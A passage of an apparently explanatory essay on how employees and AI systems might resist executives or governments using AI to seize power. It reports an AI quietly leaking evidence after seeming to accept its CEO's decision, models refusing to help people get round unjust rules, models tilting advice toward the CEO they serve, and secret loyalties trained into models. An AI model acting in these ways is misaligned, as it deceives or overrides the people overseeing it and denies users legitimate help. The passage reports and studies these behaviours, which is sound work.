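The scheme also might not happen in steps that staff could see. Forethought describes a scenario in which a chief executive orders AI systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models without any other human knowing. No row of the table would then apply, because staff would have nothing to accept or refuse.

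The initiative could also come from a government. Wiblin thinks the most dangerous arrangement is one in which the same people control the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and the AI companies. Employees would be in a different position if a lawful government made the request rather than a chief executive, because refusing might be a crime and patriotism could take the place of the company's mission in the table.

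Finally, people can change their behaviour after reading forecasts about it. An engineer who has heard of this scheme may mistake a routine exemption for an early step toward a coup. Some suspicion would be healthy, but colleagues who heard frequent false alarms would start to ignore warnings, including accurate ones.

### Giving staff a formal say

The Brookings venture capitalist wants AI staff to organize rather than rely on individual courage. He suggests that they elect a board member, form works councils (bodies through which employees in some countries advise management) and influence hiring so that companies don't recruit only "true believers". Forethought recommends strong, independent boards, secure channels for whistleblowers and protection from retaliation. It also says employees should keep their influence over AI development even after AI systems could replace them.

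Volkswagen's case is a reason not to expect too much from employee representation. Under German law, employee representatives hold half the seats on its supervisory board, and it has a powerful works council, yet the cheating lasted for nearly a decade. Representatives can't stop wrongdoing they aren't told about. Giving staff a share of the power to approve access to unguarded models, as proposed, may therefore do more than giving them a board seat, because they would get information as well as a vote.

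Staff would not always use their power as outsiders hope. A director elected by OpenAI's employees in November 2023 would very probably have voted to bring Altman back. Staff answer to nobody outside the company, and their interests differ from the public's when a slower release would lower the value of their shares. Companies can also withhold information from them. Wiblin complains that Anthropic privately promoted a draft federal law that would have made it very hard for governments to halt dangerous AI development. He says employees had little chance to object because the company did this privately. Anthropic's chief executive conceded that the company could have handled the matter better.

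The Brookings article acknowledges that no single employee may be able to stop a release and that executives control the budgets. It argues that staff have power because they are scarce, but automation would remove that scarcity. Staff who want a formal role would therefore have to obtain it while they are still hard to replace. This inference would be wrong if an AI company gave its employees new powers after AI systems had taken over most of their work.

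### Lessons from people who abandon autocrats

Political scientists have studied the related problem of how officials, soldiers and businesses stop supporting a leader who is dismantling a democracy. *Breaking Down Pillars of Support for Democratic Backsliding* (2025) examined a random sample of periods in which democracies were eroding. Campaigners were most successful at shifting these groups' loyalty when they used quiet diplomacy and built relationships. Once a group's loyalty had shifted, refusing to cooperate was a particularly successful tactic.

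People rarely change sides all at once, so loyalty can erode by small steps, just as wrongdoing can grow. Waging Nonviolence's *Why loyalty shifts are key to defeating autocrats* (2026) describes people moving gradually from active loyalty through neutrality to active disloyalty, and sometimes back again. A few people who move first can start a cascade. After the American law firm Perkins Coie resisted pressure from the Trump administration, two other firms followed and sued.

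Both that article and Just Security's *When Loyalties Shift* distinguish "breaking" with an organization, for example by resigning in public, from "binding", which means staying and persuading colleagues. Insiders can organize quietly while outsiders apply pressure. For example, when Marc Benioff, chief executive of the American software company Salesforce, called for troops in San Francisco, staff criticized him, a prominent investor resigned from the board of the company's charitable arm, and Benioff apologized.

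A resignation can also make things worse if the successor is less vigilant, as Rosendorff's was at Theranos. So employees who refuse a particular task and stay may do more good than those who leave. This is an inference from governments to companies, and it would fail if managers immediately gave the task to someone else, which will become easier as AI improves.

The evidence is weaker than the number of articles suggests. The study found only associations, and according to its acknowledgments, the Horizons Project, a pro-democracy organization, conceived and supported it. Horizons Project staff also wrote the Just Security article. AI employees face different risks too, since they could lose their jobs and shares rather than face violence.

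In the scheme described here, leak investigations would do the most harm to quiet persuasion, the method that seems to work best, because it relies on private conversations. Just Security reports that members of the Ohio National Guard discussed their doubts about deployments in encrypted group chats. OpenAI used private messages with an outside researcher in its case against the three people it dismissed. The worry about leak investigations would be overstated if staff still managed to organize at a company that searched phones.

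### Whether the AI would object

If AI systems replace staff, some of the resistance may have to come from the systems themselves. So far they seem to resist inconsistently. *PowerBench* (2026) tested how often models refuse three kinds of request. They refused 3.1 percent of those that would give the user more power, 14.5 percent of those that would take power from someone else, and 23.6 percent of those that would do both. The last figure is higher than the other two combined, by

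23.6 − (3.1 + 14.5) = 6.0 percentage points,

so the models seem to treat a power grab as worse than the sum of its parts. They were also more reluctant when a whole society would lose power. Even so, they did not refuse more than three-quarters of the power grabs, and average refusal rates ranged from 1.3 percent for one model to 35.2 percent for another.

Models can also protect bad rules by refusing to help people get round them. *Blind Refusal* (2026) collected 14,650 responses to requests for help in getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that allowed a justified exception. Models refused in 75.4 percent of the responses. In most cases they discussed the reasons against the rule but still declined. An employee trying to get round an illegitimate gag order might therefore get less help than the leader who wrote it. The two studies used different requests, so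 their refusal rates aren't directly comparable.

Whom a model reports to also affects its advice. In *Loyalty Capture* (2026), eight leading models recommended whether a fictional company should make investments that cost money now and paid off later. Two sentences in their instructions specified whether they reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. The models also saw how close the chief executive was to earning a bonus. Over 5,757 trials, those that reported to the chief executive tilted their advice toward what would help the chief executive personally. They did this without being asked, which is closer to engaged followership than to obedience.

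At the other extreme, a model may resist too much. Researchers at Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.5 in a fictional version of the company, which was about to release a model despite a failed safety test. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) reports that Claude emailed a simulated Dario Amodei, who replied that he had reviewed the evidence and would proceed. Claude told him it respected his decision, then tried to alert outside researchers. When that failed, it passed the evidence to a junior employee and helped her leak it.

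Anthropic called the leak "clear misaligned behaviour". Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, asked who would be accountable for a leak that nobody had told the model to make. Maury Shenk, who runs another AI company, warned that researchers can set up such scenarios to produce a particular outcome. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often Claude would do this in a real office.

The behaviour that alarmed the researchers closely resembles what people admire in Erika Cheung, except that she acted openly in her own name and could be held accountable. Forethought proposes a middle course, in which companies configure models to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. This would make a model's objection visible without letting the model decide alone what to leak and to whom.

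A model's willingness to object would also be one of the easiest things for a leader to remove. Whoever retrained the model to favour the leaders' instructions could train away its objections at the same time. A company could defend the change as a repair, since Anthropic already regards the covert leaking as a fault, and the engineers who approved it would be accepting a sensible answer to a real problem. To find out whether the retraining had also removed the model's objections, someone would have to test whether the new version still refused the leaders, and report the result to someone the leaders could not dismiss.
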